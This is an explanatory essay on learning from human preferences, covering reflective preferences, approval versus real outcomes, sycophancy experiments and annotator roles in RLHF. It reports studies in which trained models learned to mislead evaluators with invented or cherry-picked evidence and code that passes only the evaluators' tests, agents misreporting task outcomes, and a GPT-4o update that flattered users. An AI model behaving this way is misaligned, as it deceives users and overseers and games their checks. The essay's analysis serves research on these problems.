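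Suppose the bakery owner intends to find the weak points in her plan before she signs a lease. She believes she can do so only by reading the critical answer, but she still intends to choose the praise. She could resolve this conflict by giving up either the praise or the search for weak points. To say which she prefers on reflection, a defender of this account needs a measure of how large each change is. Most people would judge that she cares more about the lease than about a compliment. If she cared about the two about equally, the account would give no unique answer.

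Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, accepts for the sake of argument that rational people must have complete and consistent preferences. She denies that there is always one particular set that they ought to have. One of her examples is a pair of choices from the Allais paradox:

| | Option | Alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | €250 million for certain | 89% chance of €250 million, 10% chance of €1.25 billion, 1% chance of nothing |
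| Second choice | 11% chance of €250 million | 10% chance of €1.25 billion |

Many people take the certain €250 million in the first choice and the chance of €1.25 billion in the second. This combination violates the standard theory of rational choice, because the two choices differ only in an 89 per cent chance of a prize that is the same whichever option one takes. A person can become consistent by gambling in both or by playing safe in both. The theory doesn't determine which she should do, and she may have no settled attitude to risk that would decide it.

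The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped create the theory, was at first drawn to the combination of choices it rules out. After rewriting the gambles as tickets in a single lottery, he kept his first choice and reversed the second. Savage understood the problem well and reflected on it carefully. But by Thoma's argument, his decision may have created a consistent preference rather than uncovered one, and another person could reasonably have decided differently.

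A developer training a reward model can't always assume that the preference people report after reflection existed before they reflected. A user who has never thought about how much candour she would give up for kindness may decide during the interview.

### What the impossibility result rules out

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, present the difficulty as a conflict between principles. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, state the principles formally. In words, they are:

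- Normative individualism: an option can be better for a person only if she would choose it in at least one context, and it is better if she would choose it in every context.
- Choice context-independence: she makes the same choice in every context.
- Normative context-independence: what is better for her is the same in every context.
- Consumer sovereignty: in each context, what she chooses is what is better for her.

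If people's choices never depended on context, all four could hold together. But if the bakery owner chooses praise in the evening and criticism in the morning, consumer sovereignty implies that each is better for her at the time she chooses it. Normative context-independence implies that the same answer is better at both times, so the two principles can't both hold. Normative individualism doesn't determine which one to reject, because she chooses each answer in some context.

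The conflict follows almost directly from the definitions, so calling it an impossibility result overstates how surprising it is. But it does mean that a developer can't both respect every choice users make and serve a single stable preference behind those choices. Anyone who adopts reflection as the standard has already given up consumer sovereignty, and must then explain why the preference a user would have on reflection should be the same in every context. According to the 2022 paper, a general method for inferring true preferences from inconsistent choices "might be impossible", which leaves room for methods that work in particular cases.

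Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also distinguish between features that influence a choice, features the person knows about, and features that ought to count. In their example, a voter knows and cares about a politician's programme, but the politician's visibility on social media also sways him without his noticing. Flattery may sway people in the same way. But in their framework the theorist decides which features ought to count, and the voter might disagree. A developer can reduce this problem by asking people directly which features ought to count.

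### Asking people again

The simplest way to study reflection is to show people the same two answers again, with more information, and count how many change their minds. The study needs a control group that gets no new information. Suppose one answer is flattering and the other critical, and each of 100 people has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the flattering one, with or without the new information. About 60 of them will choose it. If a researcher re-asks only those 60, about 24 will switch to the critical answer by chance, and she may report that 40 per cent dropped their preference for flattery on reflection. If she re-asked everyone, about 24 of the other 40 would switch to the flattering answer, and the total choosing it would still be about 60.

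Showing people the errors can also make their second choice misleading. Once the bakery owner knows about the missing rent, she has nothing more to learn from the critical answer and can sensibly choose the praise, which would look like a considered preference for flattery. The researcher should instead ask which answer she would want to have received before she knew, or test her with a similar plan whose faults she hasn't yet heard about.

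The explanation may also change people's choices without improving their judgement. Bernheim describes an experiment on financial education that he ran with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi. They compared how much people would pay for the same investment when it was described simply and when the description was complicated. In his illustration, one asset is $10 growing at 6 per cent a day for 15 days, and the other is a promise of $24 in 15 days. The two are worth the same, so if someone would pay different prices for them, that suggests she has misunderstood compound interest, and a test of her knowledge can confirm it.

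The lessons taught people a lot about compound interest, and they became willing to pay more for investments described in the complicated way, as one would hope. But their decisions didn't get better overall. The motivational parts of the lessons had changed their behaviour, not the instruction, and people paid more whether or not it was right for them. Brandt's procedure excludes this kind of influence, but an experimenter may introduce it without noticing.

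A lesson about flattery could easily have the same effect. Suppose annotators choose the warmer answer 60 per cent of the time, both when the praise is deserved and when it is undeserved. If both rates fall to 40 per cent after the lesson, annotators have probably learned to avoid praise, but if only the rate for undeserved praise falls, they have learned to recognise undeserved praise. Without pairs in which the praise is deserved, the two outcomes would look identical, and a reward model trained on the new choices might penalise honest encouragement.

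A delay avoids persuasion, since the researcher says nothing new. But people may be in a different passing state after the delay. Infante and colleagues discuss a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, even for the same delivery time. One could say that the hungry workers were distracted, or that the others had forgotten what hunger is like.

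Someone who has just finished a business plan may want praise, and a week later she may want criticism. She could have calmed down, or she could have heard enough praise from friends. Bernheim and Rangel would count both choices, even though they conflict, unless there is a separate reason to distrust one of them. Favoring the later choice would take some reason besides its being later, such as evidence that she misread the answer the first time.

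Researchers can also ask people which features should count, and then show them where their choices conflict with their answers. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many changed their choices to fit the rule. This is better evidence of a mistake than a researcher's opinion, because the participants had picked the standard themselves.

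The same design would suit chatbot answers. Users could say whether undeserved praise should count in an answer's favour. They would then see the cases in which they had chosen such praise, and could revise either the choice or the rule. Being able to revise the rule would matter because some people may discover that they like praise more than they had admitted.

People may say they dislike flattery because saying so makes them look better. In pilot surveys that Bernheim reports, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, although such ratings were common for earlier times. People seem reluctant to admit that they are unhappy now, and they may be just as reluctant to admit that they like compliments from a machine. A stated dislike of flattery is therefore more credible if the person also acts on it, for example by turning off praise in a chatbot's settings.

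### How instructions change the answers

All these methods involve telling annotators something or asking them a new question, and either can change the preferences they express. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues deliberately produced such changes in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal.

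There are at least two sensible ways to compare such clips. One is to add up the points gained in each, and another is to measure how far each move fell short of the best move available. A vehicle that picks up coins while heading away from the goal may do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The researchers tried to steer people towards one measure or the other by showing them the relevant numbers, training them beforehand, or just rewording the question.

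Showing people the numbers brought their choices close to whichever measure the researchers were aiming for, and so did training them. Rewording the question also moved choices in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some measures in some settings. The training no longer worked when participants had to apply it to a new task, possibly because the procedure had tired them out.

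The scoring stayed the same throughout, so the participants expressed different preferences about the same goal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as a practical tool, because a developer can get people to choose the way the training formula assumes. It is also a reason for caution in studies of reflection. In the driving task, the researchers knew the points and could tell that only the manner of judging had changed. There is no points table for flattery, so if annotators choose less of it after training, the training may have helped them express what they wanted all along, or it may have taught them what the researchers wanted.

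The tasks were also fairly different from judging chatbot answers. The two measures differ because a clip contains a series of moves, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language model training treats an answer as a single step. But ordinary annotation guidelines already steer people's choices. NVIDIA's annotators were told to slightly prefer the shorter answer in a tie, so their choices in close cases can't show what they would have thought about length without that instruction.

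People may even answer a different question from the one the researcher meant. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that earlier studies found people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their responses will train an AI system, because they want it to learn good norms. An annotator might prefer a flattering answer for herself but reject it because she thinks chatbots shouldn't flatter people. Her rejection would then express a considered view without reporting what she wants to receive.

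One way to deal with the influence of wording is to use several fair wordings and report the range of answers. Bernheim does this with prices. If the price someone would accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 with circumstances that give no reason to distrust her, he concludes that it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her, without picking a single value.

The weight of a cue can be treated similarly. Suppose annotators first learn which claims in each answer are false. Each of two groups then reads a different true statement. The first reads that chatbots praise most plans, and the second reads that encouragement helps people persevere. The first group chooses the warmer answer 45 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. By the Bradley-Terry formula, warmth is worth between −0.20 and 0.41 points. A reward model that adds 1.2 points for warmth relies on a shortcut whichever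 statement people read. If another model adds 0.2 points, people's considered preferences don't settle whether that is too much.

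## Results for the user as the standard

One could judge the two answers by their results for the bakery owner. By this standard, a cue is a shortcut if rewarding it raises people's approval without making the answer better at its purpose, such as helping someone make a sound decision, get working code or learn something. The test is what happens after she reads the answer, and within a year she will know whether the bakery can pay its rent. Nobody has to work out why she liked the flattering answer or how much candour she would give up for kindness, which she may never settle.

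### Measuring approval and results separately

Suppose a researcher gives 2,000 people with sore throats the same advice, choosing at random who gets a firm version and who gets a hedged one. She asks each person straight away whether the answer was helpful. A week later she asks those who are still ill whether they have seen a doctor. She can then calculate two effects:

effect on approval = approval with the cue − approval without it

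effect on the result = average result with the cue − average result without it

Suppose 70 per cent of readers find the firm version helpful and 60 per cent the hedged one. Among readers who are still ill, 40 per cent of the firm group and 55 per cent of the hedged group have seen a doctor. The firm tone raised approval by 10 points but lowered the share who saw a doctor by 15, so any credit a reward model gives it is a shortcut. If both had risen, the firm tone would deserve some credit, even if people liked it for a silly reason.

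Researchers need to choose at random who gets firm answers because, in ordinary use, firm answers may be more common on easier questions. They also need to measure approval separately from results, since a rating of "helpfulness" mixes how pleasant the answer was with the rater's guess about what it will achieve. Few chatbot experiments do all this, and most compare whole systems, which differ in many cues at once.

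### Lectures that felt better

An experiment in physics teaching comes closer to this design than most work on AI. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, studied 149 students in two introductory courses at Harvard. They split the students at random into two groups. In the class on static equilibrium, one group heard a polished lecture while the other had an active class, and the groups swapped for the class on fluids. Both groups got the same handouts, slides and solutions. In the lecture, the lecturer solved each problem while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried the problem in small groups and then saw the same solution.

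After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and answered 12 multiple-choice questions written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials. Students in the active classes reported learning 0.56 standard deviations less than the lecture group but scored 0.46 standard deviations higher. A gain of that size would lift an average student above about two-thirds of the lecture group.

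Deslauriers and colleagues conclude that students took the effort of the active class as a sign that they were learning badly. A reward model trained on such ratings would favour explanations that feel easy to follow. But the lecture was both more fluent and more passive than the active class, and practice is a well-known way to learn. The result shows that fluency misled students about how much they had learned, but not that a fluent explanation teaches less than a clumsy one.

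The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* adds that students agreed more strongly with "I enjoyed this lecture" after the passive classes. The test can show that "I learned a great deal" is false, because that is a belief about a result, but it can't show that a student didn't enjoy the lecture.

### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured human approval and the correctness of a model's outputs before and after training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, the model wrote programs. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test.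 Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

For the questions, the researchers trained against two reward models, one based on votes from Arena and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors before | Evaluators' errors after |
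| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, reward for simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The evaluators' 58.5 per cent error rate is worse than chance, so the arguments had begun to mislead them. On questions that the second language model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved 41.0 per cent of its answers before and 65.1 per cent after.

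The trained models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. Judges have good reason to look for supporting evidence and passed tests, but training made both less informative.

Nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, so these numbers describe hurried judges. The language models were also small and are now old. But newer systems can still please people without doing the job. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people read 150 conversations in which agents attempted tasks for simulated users, and rated how satisfied the user would be. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5 per cent had failed the task, compared with 57.3 per cent of all the conversations. The ratings therefore did not distinguish success from failure. Among the transcripts that had been deliberately made worse, the one with the highest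 rating, 4.6 out of 7, stopped in the middle of the task.

*Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found a much closer match in conversations with voice systems. Across models, users' satisfaction correlated at 0.87 with the share of task steps completed. The paper calls this "only moderately" correlated, but 0.87 is high. The match was probably closer partly because these users had made their own requests, whereas *GAUGE*'s raters were reading someone else's conversation. Averaging over many conversations also removes much of the noise in individual ratings. Even so, one system that completed 64.1 per cent of the steps got a lower satisfaction score than another that completed 61.2 per cent.

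Users can only react to failures they notice. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, some failed tasks seemed finished because the agent misreported the outcome.

### Ratings after the outcome

If people's ratings go wrong because they guess badly about the outcome, a developer could ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, develop this idea. When a user rates a conversation at once, her rating reflects

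expected benefit, given what she now believes will happen.

The chatbot has just influenced the user's beliefs about the outcome, so it can raise its rating by making her too optimistic. This incentive disappears if, before rating, she sees an outcome that doesn't depend on the chatbot's description. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues have a language model simulate them. The simulation can help even if some details are wrong, as long as the chatbot can't skew it in its own favour.

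The main setting is a shop. A customer needs a television with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which of three televisions has it. Her benefit is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a television without that feature. If she buys one that has it, her benefit is the lowest price of any suitable television divided by the price she paid. For example, if she pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television costs $800, her benefit is 0.8.

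Two hundred people then shopped with one of two chatbots. One had learned from immediate ratings and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome. A language model supplied both kinds of rating. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could also return the item, which counted as regret.

| Chatbot learned from | First rating (1–5) | Second rating (1–5) | Benefit | Regret |
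| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have seen almost no difference between a chatbot that helped people and one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing.

This is strong evidence for late ratings in a simple case. The experimenters had assigned each customer a requirement, and a television either met it or didn't. Customers who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so they would not mark down a chatbot that had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. Late ratings of this kind could therefore teach a chatbot to be too discouraging. Liang and colleagues also expect difficulty where consequences unfold over many stages.

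### Code that programmers accept

Companies that sell coding assistants can easily count how often programmers accept a suggestion. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared that measure with the time programmers took to finish tasks. In the study, 243 people, mostly computing students, solved short tasks for 35 minutes. Some worked without AI, some had automatic code suggestions and some had a chat window. People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task.

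| Model | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Change in time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 29% | +10 seconds |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 27% | −64 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | −78 seconds |

Programmers accepted CodeLlama-34b's suggestions least often and rated it the least helpful, although it seems to have saved them nearly as much time as GPT-3.5. They complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat replies took about ten seconds instead of five. The delay was annoying but did not measurably slow their work.

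Most groups had only 25 to 35 people, so several of these differences could be due to chance, including the time saved with CodeLlama-34b and its lower acceptance rate compared with CodeLlama-7b. The comparison between the chat versions is more reliable. People finished tasks about 23 per cent faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, but they copied from it no more often. None of the models increased the number of tasks people completed.

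Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the pattern in time saved. Whether people keep a suggestion may therefore be a better guide to results than whether they accept it, and it takes little extra work to measure.

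Approval and behaviour agreed better in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), which studied coding agents in use. Satisfaction was 7.83 per cent lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, and users pushed code to their projects 16 per cent less often. But users' ratings did not always match the agents' results on seven standard benchmarks. The benchmarks involve no users, so a mismatch could mean that the ratings are misleading or that the benchmarks don't measure something users need.

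### Tests in place of users

Experiments with users are expensive, so researchers often use tests with known answers instead. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) combined 19 such tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety into SOS-Bench. They compared SOS-Bench scores with the preferences of a language model judge on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark meant to imitate human votes.

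The study examined what happened when developers trained models further on preferred and rejected answers. In one case, the judge's score rose from 18.0 to 40.8. Knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8 per cent and safety rose from 43.9 to 48.9, while the small gain in instruction following was within the margin of error. Knowledge also fell in the two other cases tested, by 1.0 and 1.8 points. The judge's score grew far more than any of the concrete measures. Whether the model improved overall depends on how much one values safety compared with knowledge.

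The researchers also altered one model's answers and measured how much its score from the judge fell. The score fell by 13 per cent when they changed one important fact in each answer, by 63 per cent when they compressed the answers, and by 96 per cent when they made the tone sarcastic. This is alarming if the judge is meant to reward truth, but the changes were not equally large, since a sarcastic tone affects every sentence and a single wrong fact leaves most of a long answer intact.

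The judge's scores for each model's style had a correlation of 0.999 with its overall scores, compared with 0.881 for its correctness scores. Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge prioritizes style. But the same judge gave all the scores, and its overall rating of an answer may have influenced its style rating, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked irrelevant answers as factually wrong. The altered answers are better evidence because the researchers made the changes themselves.

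SOS-Bench measures a model's knowledge and behavior under test conditions, but it doesn't directly measure how much users benefit. For example, a response can correctly identify a sore throat with trouble breathing as an emergency but put the warning where the user won't read it.

### Flattery and what people do next

Flattery may change how people treat one another. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict adapted from a Reddit post whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the author's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour.

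The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the endorsing reply, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

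Endorsement raised approval in every experiment and lowered people's willingness to make amends. When people wrote letters to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had read endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others. If making amends is the right result, endorsement is a clear shortcut.

That condition is easier to accept for the imagined conflicts, where a crowd had already found the person at fault. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral control, because people tended to read "neutral" replies as agreement. So the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from endorsement making people stubborn and how much from disapproval making them apologetic.

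An experiment with a no-chat control group gives a more favourable picture of ordinary chatbots. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or sharing $3 with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

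The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, in that 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings, from about 1.03 standard deviations without a chat to 0.81 with one. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as without a chat. Where a decision had a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Its replies still contained facts and counterarguments that the user hadn't considered.

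Users found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and it had less influence on their leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already flatter people about as much as people like. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, which is a much larger difference, so the two sets of ratings needn't conflict. A reward model that gave points for every increase in agreement could be wrong even by the standard of people's own choices.

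Both studies indicate that a reply's content does more damage than its pleasant tone. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm, human-sounding style had no significant effect on people's belief that they were right or their willingness to make amends. The endorsing replies mentioned the other person less often. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on decisions better than agreement did, and flattering language predicted it least. The Decoder quotes a case from Cheng and colleagues in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", while the top human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home. A chatbot could have praised the intention and also given that explanation. If the missing information did the harm, penalising the praise would be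 an overcorrection.

### Lists, headings and extra words

Long before chatbots existed, researchers tested whether layout helps readers, using health flyers, direct-mail letters and recipes. Readers remembered a series of items better from a bulleted list than from a paragraph. The advantage shrank when the items were of different kinds, and in two of the experiments readers remembered less of the text around the list.

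This suggests that a list of warning signs in the sore-throat answer may help people remember the signs but distract them from a sentence above it, such as one explaining that a few sore throats are bacterial. A reward model that gives every list the same bonus can't account for both effects. By this standard, a list deserves points when its items are what the reader most needs to remember.

Headings also help only in some cases. Lorch and Lorch, in *Effects of headings on text recall and summarization*, found that headings improved recall of unfamiliar topics but not of familiar ones. In *Effects of Headings on Text Processing Strategies*, students who had headings, or training in making a mental outline, remembered a text's 12 topics and their order better than students who had neither. Headings can also draw attention away from topics that lack them. When only half the topics in a text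 had headings, readers were less likely to include the other half in a summary than when no topic had a heading.

Added length can help too, if it makes the connections between facts clearer. *Beyond Readability* describes a study in which researchers rewrote notes from a medical visit to be more coherent. The notes grew from 326 words to 1,219, and readers recalled the longer version better. A similar revision of a document about a clinical trial raised the median number of points recalled from 9.0 to 10.5, but readers made just as many errors and the benefit was unclear. Length had some value in the first case because the extra words made the notes more coherent, as one would expect if length is a cue that stands in for coverage.

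All these experiments used ordinary documents, and someone who asks a chatbot about one symptom reads differently from a student preparing for a recall test. But the same method would be easy to apply to chatbots' answers. Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) gave 4,563 people either original texts or versions that a language model had simplified, then tested their understanding with multiple-choice questions. Researchers could use this design to test whether people understand an answer better as a list or as a paragraph, and ask which they prefer.

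### When there is no result to measure

The only result to measure for a poem about an optimistic goldfish is whether the reader likes it. Other requests have results that are too rare to study. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 people who read one version of the sore-throat answer miss an emergency, and a better layout would cut that to 5. An experiment would need about 47,000 readers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, while about 50 votes would be enough to detect a 70 per cent preference for one version. Developers will have far more data on approval than on results, so they will usually have to use results to check a few cues rather than to train on every answer.

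Results can also change with time. Liang and colleagues define a user's benefit as a sum over future moments, in which each later moment counts for a little less:

benefit = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...

Here r is how well things go at each moment, and γ, a number of at most 1, sets how much the future counts. Say praise is worth 1 point to the bakery owner today, and the rent she overlooked sets her back 3 points in six months. If γ is 0.9 per month, the total is 1 − 3 × 0.9⁶, or about −0.59, a net harm. If γ is 0.8, the total is about +0.21, a net benefit. The facts are the same in both cases, so someone has to decide how much the future counts.

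Long-term effects are also hard to attribute to a cue. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the kind of chatbot people received had no significant effect. People who chose to use theirs more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but that may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

Even a measurable result may be the wrong one to judge an answer by. A developer could judge the sore-throat answer by whether people saw a doctor, how soon they felt better, how much they worried or how much they cost the health service. An answer that sends everyone to a doctor does well on doctor visits and badly on cost. Conlon and Schwardmann could say that advice improved estimates of a tax bill, because those have a correct answer. But when two people give more similar shares of $3 to a stranger, neither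 has necessarily made a better decision.

A strict reading of the standard would also count every taste as a shortcut. If people enjoy a numbered list but learn no more from it, the list raises approval without changing the result, even though it made their reading more pleasant. Praise can matter more to users than a pleasant read. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users describe ChatGPT's affirmation as support in a difficult time, while about 9 per cent of the discussions raise serious concerns, such as the validation of harmful thoughts.

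If enjoyment counts as one of the results, approval partly measures the result and can no longer serve as an independent comparison. It helps to ask people separately how much they enjoyed an explanation and how much they think they learned, as was done with the physics students. A reward model could then give a list the points that people's enjoyment supports and withhold those that come from a false belief about what they learned. Test scores can't determine how many correct answers a more enjoyable explanation is worth.

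## Who is entitled to set the standard

In practice, the developer usually decides how many correct answers to give up for a more enjoyable explanation, and whether to rely on users, doctors or later results when they conflict. It does this by choosing the annotators, writing their instructions and ruling on which of their choices are errors. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely say what role they want annotators to play, and describes three possible roles.

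### Extension, evidence and authority

Under extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to the many cases the designers have no time for. Under evidence, they help the designers learn a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's view, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. Under authority, annotators decide on the public's behalf, like a small legislature.

If annotators have authority, designers have a reason to act on their decisions even when they think the annotators decided badly. Evidence only gives designers a reason to believe something. A lone crowd worker doesn't have this authority. According to Coyne, a group could gain it if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the company had agreed to follow their decisions.

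What counts as an annotator's error depends on her role. Suppose she prefers an answer about a sore throat that uses a numbered list, while the designers prefer a paragraph. Suppose she also accepts the answer's claim that the cause must be a virus.

| Role | Her preference for the list | Her belief about the virus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | An error, because the designers would have chosen the paragraph | An error if the designers would have rejected the claim |
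| Evidence about a fact | No error, because there is no fact to get wrong | An error, even if the designers believe the claim too |
| Evidence about a community's view | One data point, which can't be wrong by itself | A sign that the claim persuades people |
| Authority | A vote that the designers should respect | A vote on something that voting can't settle |

OpenAI and Anthropic took different approaches in 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote in the InstructGPT paper that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the labelling instructions, used a shared chat room to answer questions about difficult cases, and tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Coyne classes this approach as extension.

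A cut-off score for annotators can exclude people for their tastes as well as their mistakes. Suppose a screening test has 20 pairs, layout decides 6 of them, and the pass mark is above 70 per cent. An applicant who agrees with the designers on the other 14 but has the opposite taste in layout scores 70 per cent and fails. If the designers like lists, the remaining annotators will like them too, and the reward model will be trained on data in which nearly everyone prefers lists.

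Anthropic's researchers chose not to define "helpful" and "harmless", and "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They picked workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a few for very poor work, so an unusual taste in layout would not have disqualified anyone. Coyne classes this as evidence, partly because the researchers hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". But the researchers also said they aimed to test training techniques, and for that purpose it may not matter much what the workers' choices are evidence of.

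Neither company kept to one role. OpenAI also asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that was sensitive for various groups, which is a question about their knowledge. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers on Slack, so its researchers' opinions could influence theirs. Vague instructions also confuse the roles. An annotator told only that answers should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may apply company policy while a colleague applies her own taste. The two can disagree without either making a mistake, and Coyne suggests this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

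### Different roles for different questions

Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements on separate qualities and choosing the annotators' role for each one.

| Question | Recommended role | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about what customers like | No tone is objectively correct, and the company owns the model |
| Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Authority | There is a fact, but whether to refuse to answer is a question of democratic legitimacy |
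| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about the community's view | The community's standards decide what is offensive |
| Is the advice on a medicine's dosage correct? | Evidence about a fact | The answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion |

The cues that researchers call biases don't fit neatly into this scheme. An excited tone is a matter of style, but "your sore throat comes from a virus" is a factual claim made in a firm tone. A longer answer may be padded, or it may cover more. A developer would have to separate these components before letting designers set the standard for tone and doctors set the standard for accuracy.

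The separate scores also need weights. If the designers' score favours a cheerful answer by one point and the doctors' score favours a gloomier one by two, someone has to decide whether those points are worth the same. Coyne leaves this open, noting that ordinary reward models also contain such weights and that the same question arises about whether designers, evidence or the public should determine them.

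### The company's property and the user's claim

Coyne argues that tone should be left to the designers, mainly because the company owns the model and has an interest in its own reputation, and perhaps in its freedom of speech. Designers may want to know what customers like, but in Coyne's view they have no moral duty to consult anyone about style, because "others lack standing in this matter".

A company has a convincing claim to set its chatbot's general manner. A newspaper can have a sober house style, and a reader who finds it dull can buy another paper. But a newspaper prints one text for everybody, while a chatbot writes an answer for one person, often about her own health or money. If she asks for a paragraph instead of a list, agreeing does almost no harm to the company or its reputation. Her claim to decide how the chatbot addresses her therefore seems stronger than the company's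 claim to refuse. The company has a better reason to refuse if she asks the chatbot to insult her neighbours.

Owning the model also doesn't make a company right about what is useful. A restaurant is entitled to salt its food heavily, but customers who dislike the food aren't mistaken about their own taste. If a company's target is usefulness to the person asking, its ownership of the model is no evidence that prose is more useful than a list. The company could instead make its house style the target. A reward model that scored lists as highly as readers do might then be taking a shortcut, but the company should say that it is enforcing its own style. Coyne warns against presenting the designers' decisions as the annotators', because that makes the company seem less responsible for the results than it is.

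Responsibility is a better reason than ownership for letting designers set the standard and overrule any annotator. If they have that authority, it is clear whom to blame when an answer does harm.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because users had approved of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

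The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company reported no experiment that isolated the effect of these ratings.

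Before the release, the company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some in-house testers were concerned about its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and the company had no test for it yet. The company chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

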